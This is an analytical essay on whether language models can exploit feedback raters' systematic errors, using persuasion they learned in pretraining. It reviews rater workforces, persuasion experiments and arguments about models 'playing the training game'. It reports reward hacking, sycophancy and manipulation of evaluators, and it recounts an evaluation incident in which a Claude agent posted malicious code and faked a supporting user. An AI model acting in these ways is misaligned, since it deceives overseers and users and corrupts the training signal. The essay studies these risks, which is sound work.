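# Does knowing how to persuade the public help a language model win over its feedback raters?

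## What is the argument that feedback raters are not the public?

### How feedback training works

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers build in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, including books, websites, forum threads and computer code. Plenty of that text is meant to change people's minds (advertisements, campaign speeches) or explains how to do so (sales manuals, psychology textbooks). A model cannot predict such writing well without learning a good deal about what persuades people.

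A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully. The second stage, feedback training, makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people approve of. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as which is more harmful. Second, the developer combines the rankings where more than one person has ranked the same output. Third, the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model so that it more often produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive, and training needs scores for far more outputs than anyone could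 read.

Raters, also called annotators or labelers, do the ranking and are paid to judge outputs for training or evaluation. User feedback comes from people using the finished product, who click a thumbs up or vote for one of two answers. Some developers also use AI graders, language models that judge outputs in place of a person, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

In the usual set-up the reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

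P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. Training fits the reward model to the choices raters made.

An answer's correctness, a rater's judgement of it, and the reward it earns in training are easy to confuse. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates the first two by assuming that each output has a true quality, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that raters only express preferences about it. Judgement differs from correctness when a rater misses a bug and approves the program. Reward can also differ from judgement, as when a reward model gives a high score to a repeated phrase that would irritate any human rater. Either gap allows reward hacking, which Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward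 Hacking in AI*, describes as pursuing an unintended strategy that scores well, but only the first involves winning over a person. A rising reward during training is weak evidence that anyone has been fooled, since the language model may have found a fault in the reward model instead.

### Random and systematic error

Raters make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends heavily on their pattern. Suppose a model can answer hard questions in a plain style, which is right 70% of the time, or in a confident style, which drops every caveat and is right 60% of the time. A rater marks each answer right or wrong, and training shifts the model toward the style that gets more approvals.

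One group of raters misjudges a fifth of all answers at random, whatever the style. A second group makes mistakes only on wrong answers written in a confident tone, and accepts half of them.

| | Plain style | Confident style |
|---|---|---|
| Actually correct | 70% | 60% |
| Approved by raters with random errors | 62% | 56% |
| Approved by raters with systematic errors | 70% | 80% |

The first group makes twice as many mistakes as the second (20% against an average of 10% over the two styles), but its verdicts favour the more accurate style, while the second group's favour the less accurate one.

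The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that a rater rejects. If neither rate varies by style, the difference in approval between two styles equals their difference in accuracy multiplied by one minus the sum of the two rates. In the example, that factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a ten-point lead in accuracy becomes a six-point lead in approval. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on learning from noisy rewards, calls this factor *J* and uses it to measure how far a checker's decisions are from random guessing. As long as *J* is above zero, theory predicts that learning will be slower but still go in the right direction.

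Extra raters also reduce random error. A majority vote of three independent raters cuts a 20% error rate to about 10%. It doesn't help with the second group, where each rater has a 50% chance of accepting a wrong but confident answer, because the majority then has the same 50% chance.

A model can exploit raters' errors only if it can change its output in a way that makes those errors more likely. Random errors can't be exploited, because the first group approves a wrong answer one time in five however the model words it. When errors are systematic, the model can make them more likely, in this case by using a confident tone. It can learn to do this without understanding why the tone works, because training makes approved outputs more frequent.

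The same contrast appears in the reward model's formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes raters by a number β, which is larger the more closely their choices follow the underlying quality of the answers. Careless raters have a low β, which shrinks all differences in score by the same factor without changing the order of the answers. A shared taste for confidence instead adds a bonus to every confident answer, and a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly will learn that bonus too.

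Experiments support much of this, but they also show that random error can do damage even though nobody can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers, cites a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions given to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the share was 30%, although in theory it should only have learned more slowly. In a different experiment, reversing 10% of individual rewards, rather than all the rewards for a question, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors, using a checker that consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of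 error, training was slower, stopped improving early, or collapsed. All of these experiments used automatic checkers, so they show how training responds to errors but not which errors human raters make.

Some evidence suggests that raters' errors follow a pattern. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, these were judgements of value, where a "correct" answer is hard to define, and a directional lean alone does not establish a weakness that a model could use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the example above. It lists preferring a fluent wrong answer and mistaking length for helpfulness among the common errors in preference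 data.

### The worry that models will win approval they have not earned

Item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, states the problem in its most general form. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings will therefore also predict those errors, and it will correctly predict higher scores for outputs that trigger them. A system that maximised those scores would search for such outputs. Yudkowsky concludes that this kills the people giving the ratings, but his conclusion concerns a system that learns and maximises the ratings perfectly. Present training does neither, and how much of the problem appears well short of that limit is an empirical question. The argument does not depend on where the knowledge of human error comes from.

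Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* gave a more detailed account in 2022. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many difficult tasks. To predict varied text very accurately, Alex has to learn general principles, including "intuitive psychology", that it can then apply in new situations. It also comes to understand its own training, including the psychology of its raters. Because the raters make systematic errors, a well-chosen falsehood sometimes gets a higher reward than honesty, and training pushes Alex towards whatever gets the higher reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

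Some of Cotra's comparisons involve the public, and others involve judges who are more like raters. A barista who is extra charming to get tips and an advertiser who uses shady rhetoric are both trying to influence the public. But Cotra also describes an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks, and imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when a model that had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun would have scored better by hiding it. The professor and the churchmen are educated judges whose own standards cause the error.

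Cotra considers hiring more thoughtful and better-informed raters who take longer over each judgement, and expects this to improve everyday behaviour. Alex would then have an incentive to manipulate those raters instead, and Cotra thinks it would probably sometimes find a way. In this scenario, Alex can do frontier science on its own and is trained by a company that takes only basic precautions. The argument shows why better raters would not remove the incentive to manipulate, but a skeptic can still question whether a given model could act on it.

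The most recent prominent warning comes from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the odds of an AI takeover within three years at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and nobody could stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that part of the concern is that RLHF gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If so, models are already responding to evaluators in particular, not just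 to people in general.

Christiano's main illustration was an incident from a safety evaluation by the AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. Fake supporters are an old trick for swaying the public, and here a model tried it on a skilled individual doing a job. But the maintainer was not rating the model, so the incident isn't evidence that feedback training had rewarded the trick.

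According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano does think that building better graders and fixing reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. A skeptic about today's systems could accept this and ask how far current raters fall short.

### The skeptical reply

The worry about incentives becomes more pressing if models arrive at feedback training already knowing how to persuade. A model that had to discover every human weakness by trial and error might be slow to find the useful ones. One that had absorbed centuries of advertising and rhetoric would have a stock of tactics ready to try. The skeptical reply is aimed at this stock. No single source sets it out whole, and the version here is a reconstruction:

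1. A model's knowledge of persuasion comes from text by and about the general public.
2. Raters differ from the public in ways that matter. Companies screen them or hire them for their expertise, and they work from guidelines and rubrics under time limits.
3. Tactics that work on the public therefore fail on raters.
4. A model could not easily find tactics that work specifically on raters during training.

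So what a model learned about persuasion in pretraining is no ready-made resource for winning undeserved approval.

This argument has some merit. A shopper may hurry to buy because a website claims that only two items are left, or trust a face cream because an actor recommends it. These tactics have no obvious use against a rater who is marking a mathematical proof with the solution at hand, because the rater is not buying anything and the rubric focuses on the steps of the proof.

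But premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if the difference between the two groups removes whatever the tactic depends on. Confident wording, for example, works on readers who cannot check a claim themselves, and a rater with a degree, a rubric and four minutes may be unable to check it either. In that case the tactic would still work, despite the rater's degree and rubric. Premise 1 has a similar gap. Even if all the text were about the public, Cotra's point about general principles would still apply, since a regularity such as "people trust a source that cites evidence" may hold for raters because they are people.

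The first three premises cover only tactics that the model reuses unchanged. The skeptic also needs premise 4 for the conclusion to be reassuring. If training could readily adapt those tactics to raters, or find new ones, pretraining would still have supplied useful raw material, and raters would end up approving bad answers anyway.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who reanalysed a well-known experiment on models that mislead their evaluators, call feedback from annotators "importantly different from user feedback". They accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has already happened in real products through user feedback. But they question how far those incentives show up in ordinary training with paid raters, which gives some support to premise 2. They do not claim that raters resist the tactics that work on the public, or that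 knowledge from pretraining is useless against raters, so they do not defend the whole argument.

A tactic carries over if it persuades the public and also leads raters to rate answers higher than they deserve. As worded, premise 3 is the strong claim that no tactic carries over, so a single well-documented one would refute it. A more cautious skeptic would say only that fewer tactics work on raters, or that the same ones work less well. This weaker claim is much more plausible, but it is less reassuring than it may seem.

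The earlier example of two answering styles shows why. Suppose members of the public accept 50% of wrong answers given in a confident tone, and trained raters accept only 30%. The weak reading is then true by a wide margin. But raters would still approve 72% of the confident answers (the 60% that are correct, plus 30% of the remaining 40%) and 70% of the plain ones, so training would favour the less accurate style. Raters would have to accept fewer than 25% of the wrong confident answers for training to favour the plain style.

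That threshold exists only because the confident style in the example is ten points less accurate. Many tactics don't reduce accuracy, because they work through surface features, such as length, formatting or tone, which can change while correctness stays the same. If both styles were right 70% of the time, raters' approval of any wrong answers for their tone alone would be enough to tip training towards the confident style.

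## Who rates the outputs of language models, and under what conditions?

According to premise 2 of the skeptical reply, raters are screened or expert workers with written criteria and limited time. Each part is true of some raters, but few match the whole description. Some never took a screening test, some rate answers far outside their field, and some experts never see the outputs their work helps to score.

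### The raters of the early chatbots

OpenAI described its raters in unusual detail when it introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

Applicants first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how often these judgements matched their own. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate requests and listed the topics on which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but their final choice was subjective. The test therefore favoured tactful people who already largely agreed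 with OpenAI's researchers. It did not directly measure whether applicants could spot a convincing falsehood.

The successful applicants worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they rated outputs for training, and the researchers reversed this order only for the final evaluations. A rater who followed the training instructions exactly might have chosen a useful answer with a factual error over an accurate but less useful one. The model would then have earned approval for a false statement without deceiving the rater.

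Pairs of raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right answer and raters erred independently, each rater would have been right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But raters also agree more often when they share a systematic error.

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without a screening test. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did (77.3% of the time) and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. This preliminary comparison can't show which group was more accurate, but it gives no sign that screening changed raters' preferences much.

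Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a lighter approach and mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). About 80% of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short online tasks for money. The researchers picked out the most prolific workers and kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not select for the quality of the judgements. When they checked later, raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

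The longer version of these raters' instructions warned that the model often invented facts, statistics and websites, and advised them to view any link "with great suspicion". Yet the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they noticed that raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work, though clicking on one would have revealed the problem in seconds. Some raters may never have opened the longer instructions, which were on a separate page. Even so, the episode counts against premise 2, because raters rewarded invented links even though Anthropic had warned about them in writing.

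OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions using a web browser, had more careful raters. They usually had at least an undergraduate degree, completed a paid trial of a few hours, and earned an hourly wage. Each comparison took them about 10 minutes on average. The researchers did around 100 of the same tasks and agreed with the raters 74% of the time.

All of these workforces were small. The top five contractors on *WebGPT* supplied about half of its data, and at one stage about 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's. A weakness shared by five people would hardly matter in an advertising campaign, but here it could bias half of the ratings. Still, most of what a reward model learns seems to apply to raters in general. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from four fifths of their raters, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6%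 accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters in the training data.

### How a company buys ratings

By 2026, professional workforces were producing the data for the most popular models. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical overview of the same name) describes how a developer hires such a workforce.

The developer first finds a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. They then agree on instructions, which can be long documents listing many priorities and awkward cases. The developer has to book work in high demand, such as rating mathematics or code, weeks ahead. The vendor delivers the ratings in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A fairly small contract costs around $500,000.

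The developer spends the first weeks on calibration, reviewing the raters' work, narrowing the goals, and throwing away a larger share of the data than it will later. By the fourth or fifth week, the ratings should be visibly improving the model, although Lambert warns that this doesn't always happen.

Calibration gives the developer a chance to catch a tactic that is working on raters. If raters favour padded answers in the first batch, the developer can change the instructions before the second. But this only works for problems the developer notices. Lambert considers biases towards length and formatting relatively easy to detect and reduce. Sycophancy is harder, because it comes from human tendencies that developers often don't think to mention in their criteria.

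Developers prefer to collect ratings on outputs from the model they are training or a closely related one. Anthropic was already doing this in 2022, when it retrained its models on fresh ratings roughly every week. Raters therefore soon see any new habit a model picks up. That makes the habit easier to catch, but if raters like it, their approval becomes part of the data for the next round of training.

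### Experts who write rubrics

The work has also changed. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", the industry had grown worried that chatbots trained on raters' scores sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

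Much of this business goes through Mercor, a San Francisco company that began by recruiting software engineers. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places experts, including doctors and lawyers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that applicants take a video interview with an AI system and that contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

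One of Mercor's contractors, a former journalist and marketing writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed everything that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose AI she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it.

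Pay for this work varies widely. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour in early December 2026, and most rates fell between $35 and $150, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that one platform offered $300 an hour and another $24 for work in law, medicine and finance. This gap suggests that "expert" covers people with very different qualifications. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the workforce.

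An expert who writes a rubric may never see the answers it is used to score, since an AI grader can apply it afterwards. A charming tone can't influence an expert who doesn't read the answers, so to gain undeserved approval the model has to exploit a gap in the rubric or a weakness in the grader. For example, a lawyer might include the criterion "cites a relevant case". An answer could meet it by citing a real case on the right subject that doesn't support the argument. The lawyer would probably notice this if they read the answer, but might not think to rule it out when writing the rubric.

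The same workers also do ordinary rating. Mercor next offered Katya work assessing conversations between a chatbot and real users, using criteria such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The training call was at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she would have signed the contract. Afraid that this job might disappear too, she worked until she had to sleep.

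### Generalists who rate Gemini

Many of the people who rate Gemini, Google's chatbot, work for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers from seven to ten contractors.

Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises what some of these raters told the Guardian in 2025. People with no special expertise had to verify answers about astrophysics, architecture and medicine, for $16 to $21 an hour. One rater felt pressure to work faster while handling information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just received the diagnosis looking up the text she was editing.

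GlobalLogic's raters could once skip a prompt if they lacked an essential skill for it, such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 TechCrunch obtained new guidance that removed this option: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. One rater replied that the point of skipping had surely been to pass the task to someone better.

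Google answered that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. That is reasonable if Google treats their scores as measures of style and format. But if a rater who can't follow the chemistry gives an answer one overall score, that score will depend heavily on surface features.

Short deadlines also make rating harder. A 2023 Bloomberg report, quoted in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, found deadlines as short as three minutes. By 2025, GlobalLogic's raters were describing strict limits of about five minutes, according to Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, which summarizes Wired's reporting. In 2023, guidelines for Bard, as Gemini was then called, let raters rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and added: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example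 concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Google says these ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rater who is tricked does not directly reward a model in training. The rating could still have an indirect effect, for instance if a company used such measurements to choose which version of a model to release. The reports are therefore stronger evidence about raters' working conditions than about what shapes Gemini.

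### Raters and the public compared

Raters differ from the public in at least six ways, some of which could make them harder for a model to persuade and others easier.

| | Member of the public | Rater | Likely effect on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anyone the message reaches | Someone with suitable judgements, writing or expertise | Harder to persuade within their own field |
| Instructions | None | Guidelines or a rubric | Harder to persuade with tactics the developer foresaw |
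| Stake in the answer | May buy, vote or act on it | Rarely uses it | Harder to tempt, but less likely to discover a mistake |
| Incentives and auditing | No pay and no audit | Pay, monitoring and sometimes spot checks | Harder if audits test accuracy, easier if pay favours speed |
| Time | As much as they like | Often three to ten minutes | Easier under a short limit |
| Means of checking | Web search, or trying the answer out | Anything from a quick search to a full solution | Much harder with a solution or test, otherwise often easier |

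Selecting raters for a skill protects them only on tasks that use that skill. A pharmacist would notice a dangerous dose that a good writer might miss, but has no such advantage with a legal argument. Choosing raters who agree with the developer can exclude people who would have objected to a mistake the developer also makes, so it reduces random error but leaves some systematic error in place.

Guidelines can make tactics work on raters that would fail on the public. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When someone asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Most people would find this answer irritating, but raters had learned to look for cautious wording.

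Raters usually have less at stake in an answer than users do. They aren't buying anything, so they are poor targets for sales tactics, but they are also less likely to discover an answer's mistakes. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out at dinner, when a rater has already moved on to other tasks. Sometimes raters have a more personal stake, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, where they wrote their own prompts and then judged the answers, which put them in much the same position as users. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers in order to avoid sycophancy.

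Paying raters per task can discourage them from checking facts. If a company pays $2 per comparison, a rater who takes five minutes over each one earns $24 an hour, but a rater who spends another ten minutes checking facts earns only $8. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Mechanical Turk, where pay per task encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to get high-quality work from people they could pay by the hour. Job insecurity may have a similar effect, because people who are worried about their jobs have good reason to keep to time limits. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI project lost their jobs in 2025 after asking for better pay and conditions and trying to unionise, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

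Auditing could correct for this, but only if the auditor can see the mistake. An auditor who reads as quickly as the rater did may miss the same polished falsehood and give the rater full marks for approving it. Many ratings never get a second look. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were each judged by only one rater, because OpenAI wanted to save money.

A time limit can prevent raters from checking facts at all. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers takes four minutes. A rater with a five-minute limit has one minute left to check facts, compare the answers and fill in the form. Members of the public often read carelessly too, but they can stop to check a claim if they become suspicious.

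How raters can check an answer probably matters most, because it determines how much effect the other five differences can have. A rater with a correct solution, or a program that tests the code, doesn't need to rely on the answer's tone. Without such help, a rater may know less than the person who asked. InstructGPT's raters couldn't see the context in which a customer would use an answer, and some relied on a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

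### What counts as persuading a rater?

Whether a tactic has misled a rater also depends on the rater's job. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between raters who extend the developer's judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority of their own.

Raters who extend the developer's judgement handle cases the developer has no time for and try to answer as the developer would. InstructGPT's screening of raters for agreement with researchers fits this role well. A tactic misleads such a rater if it wins approval the developer would have refused. The developer can check for this by mixing in examples it has already judged, often called gold labels. But if the tactic would also have worked on the developer, the rater has still answered as the developer would, so the check won't detect it.

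Raters who provide evidence tell the developer something it doesn't already know. Some report on facts, such as whether a dose is safe, and need relevant knowledge to do so. If a tactic gets them to approve an unsafe dose, their evidence is false. Others report on what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. If flattery pleases raters and the public equally, raters who approve of it are reporting public taste correctly, but the developer makes an error if it treats popularity as a sign of accuracy.

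Raters with authority help decide how the system should behave. Their choices count even when the developer disagrees, because the raters represent the wider population. If a good argument changes their minds, that is no more a fault in them than it would be in a voter. Deceiving them is still wrong, because it interferes with a decision that is theirs to make.

This last role is hard to reconcile with premise 2. Coyne argues that raters can have such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population. A developer who wants raters to have that authority should therefore recruit people who resemble the public, including in their weaknesses. Hiring only experts would make raters harder to fool on technical questions but less representative.

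One rating task can give raters several roles. Anthropic's raters used their own idea of helpfulness, which looks like a matter of preference, but also had to avoid rewarding falsehoods, which requires evidence. Coyne recommends splitting such tasks and designing each part for its own purpose. For example, doctors might check the medical facts in an answer while a representative panel judges its manner. A warm tone could then raise the panel's score without raising the score for accuracy, provided the doctors ignored it.

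### Where the public does the rating

Some feedback comes from the public, through thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and votes in products such as ChatGPT. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Nobody screens these raters, gives them guidelines or supervises them, so a tactic that persuades the public needs no adapting to work on them.

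Lambert explains that some developers train directly on user feedback, while others use it only to compare models. User feedback has an advantage over paid ratings because users know what they were asking for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to guess the user's intent from the prompt and could guess wrong.

Developers reveal very little about how they combine these sources. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all of its human preference data and a description of how the data was collected. Many newer teams avoid the expense of collecting human preferences by using AI graders or ready-made reward models, but these can still depend on human raters indirectly.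 Particle News mentions internal documents about using GlobalLogic raters' work to automate rating.

The mix of raters matters because raters who ignore flattery don't cancel out those who reward it. Suppose that 80% of a model's reward comes from experts and 20% from user votes, and that users give flattering answers ten extra points. If the experts ignore flattery, a flattering answer still gains two points overall. To remove that advantage, the experts would have to take off at least 2.5 points for flattery.

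## Does pretraining teach only how the general public is persuaded?

Language models can persuade the general public, and several large experiments have measured how they do it. According to premise 1 of the skeptical reply, a model's knowledge of persuasion comes from text by and about the general public. But pretraining text also covers examiners, reviewers and raters, and a model may have learned from it how these people judge.

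### What works on the public

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The 19 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most advanced available in May 2025. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

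The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, the most of the eight. Two techniques from research on political campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's own views.

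The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else that changed along with the number of claims may have caused part of the persuasion.

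Accuracy often fell. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make information up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect, since a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of true ones that support its case.

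Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some also received details such as age and party, but this increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. Models persuaded people almost as well without this information, which a model in training also lacks about the individual rater who will judge its answer.

Pretraining supplied some of this skill. Among models given the same later training in conversation, using ten times as much computing power for pretraining added 1.8 points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. The models also made about one more claim per conversation,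 and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

Not all newer models become more persuasive when told to use many facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the American issues of the federal minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. The first experiment reused the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues word for word. The second, in November 2025, compared plain and fact-heavy instructions again on newer models. The effects below are increases in the share of people who took the model's side, so they are not comparable with the points on the 100-point scale.

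| Model | Plain instructions | Fact-heavy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |

The margins of error are wide, and the gains for Claude and Grok are small. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, especially since the older GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment.

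To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model score 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no detectable link with how much people's views shifted. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly associated with larger shifts. Affirming people's concerns and appealing to moral values were also associated with larger shifts, while hedging and direct rebuttal were associated with smaller ones. These are only correlations, and a model may become bolder with someone who already seems receptive and argue more with someone who resists.

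All of these models were trying to persuade because somebody had told them to. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared models told to argue one side with models that simply discussed the issue. Models told to argue one side moved American voters by more than 10 points, but the researchers found no persuasive effect without that instruction. A model can therefore know how to persuade and not do so. The worry about feedback training is that rewards for approval could have the same effect as the instruction.

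### A change of opinion is not a rating

These experiments measure how far people move towards a position, while a rating measures how much someone approves of an answer. A person may finish a conversation unconvinced and still think the model argued very well. A rater grading an explanation of the minimum wage might mark it down for ending with a suggestion to call a state representative, even though such suggestions were associated with the largest shifts in opinion.

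Nor can we convert one measure into the other. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50. In neither case would we know how often a rater would prefer the more persuasive answer to a plainer one. Political opinions also have no answer key, so a shift in opinion is not in itself a mistake, whereas undeserved approval is one by definition. An experiment on raters therefore has to establish how good the answers really were.

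The participants were more like raters than premise 2 suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. Chen and colleagues also used Prolific. Participants in both studies were therefore much like the Mechanical Turk workers whom Anthropic selected partly for their writing. The main difference is that the participants gave their opinions about politics, while the Mechanical Turk workers judged answers. For raters of this kind, the method of recruitment can't explain why they would resist persuasion, so a skeptic has to explain why the task of rating would make them resistant.

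Aldahoul and colleagues expected persuasion to work less well on voters who followed the news or took an interest in politics, but found no such difference. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that engaged people are harder to persuade. However, being interested in politics doesn't make someone an expert, and none of these voters had the job of checking what the model told them.

### When people weigh arguments and when they rely on cues

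Predicting which tactics will also work on raters requires some account of why they work. One of the best-known accounts in social psychology is the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in seven principles in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about the content of a message.

According to the theory, people want to hold correct opinions but vary in how much effort they can or will put into forming them. Someone who is motivated and able to think about a message weighs its arguments, so strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. Someone who lacks the motivation or the ability takes the peripheral route and relies on cues, which are simple signs that a message can be trusted, such as an expert source, an attractive speaker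 or a large number of arguments.

They illustrate this with a tax reform proposal from the Secretary of the Treasury. One person goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out what they would owe under the new system. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. Both may end up with the same opinion, but a flaw in the plan could change only the first person's mind.

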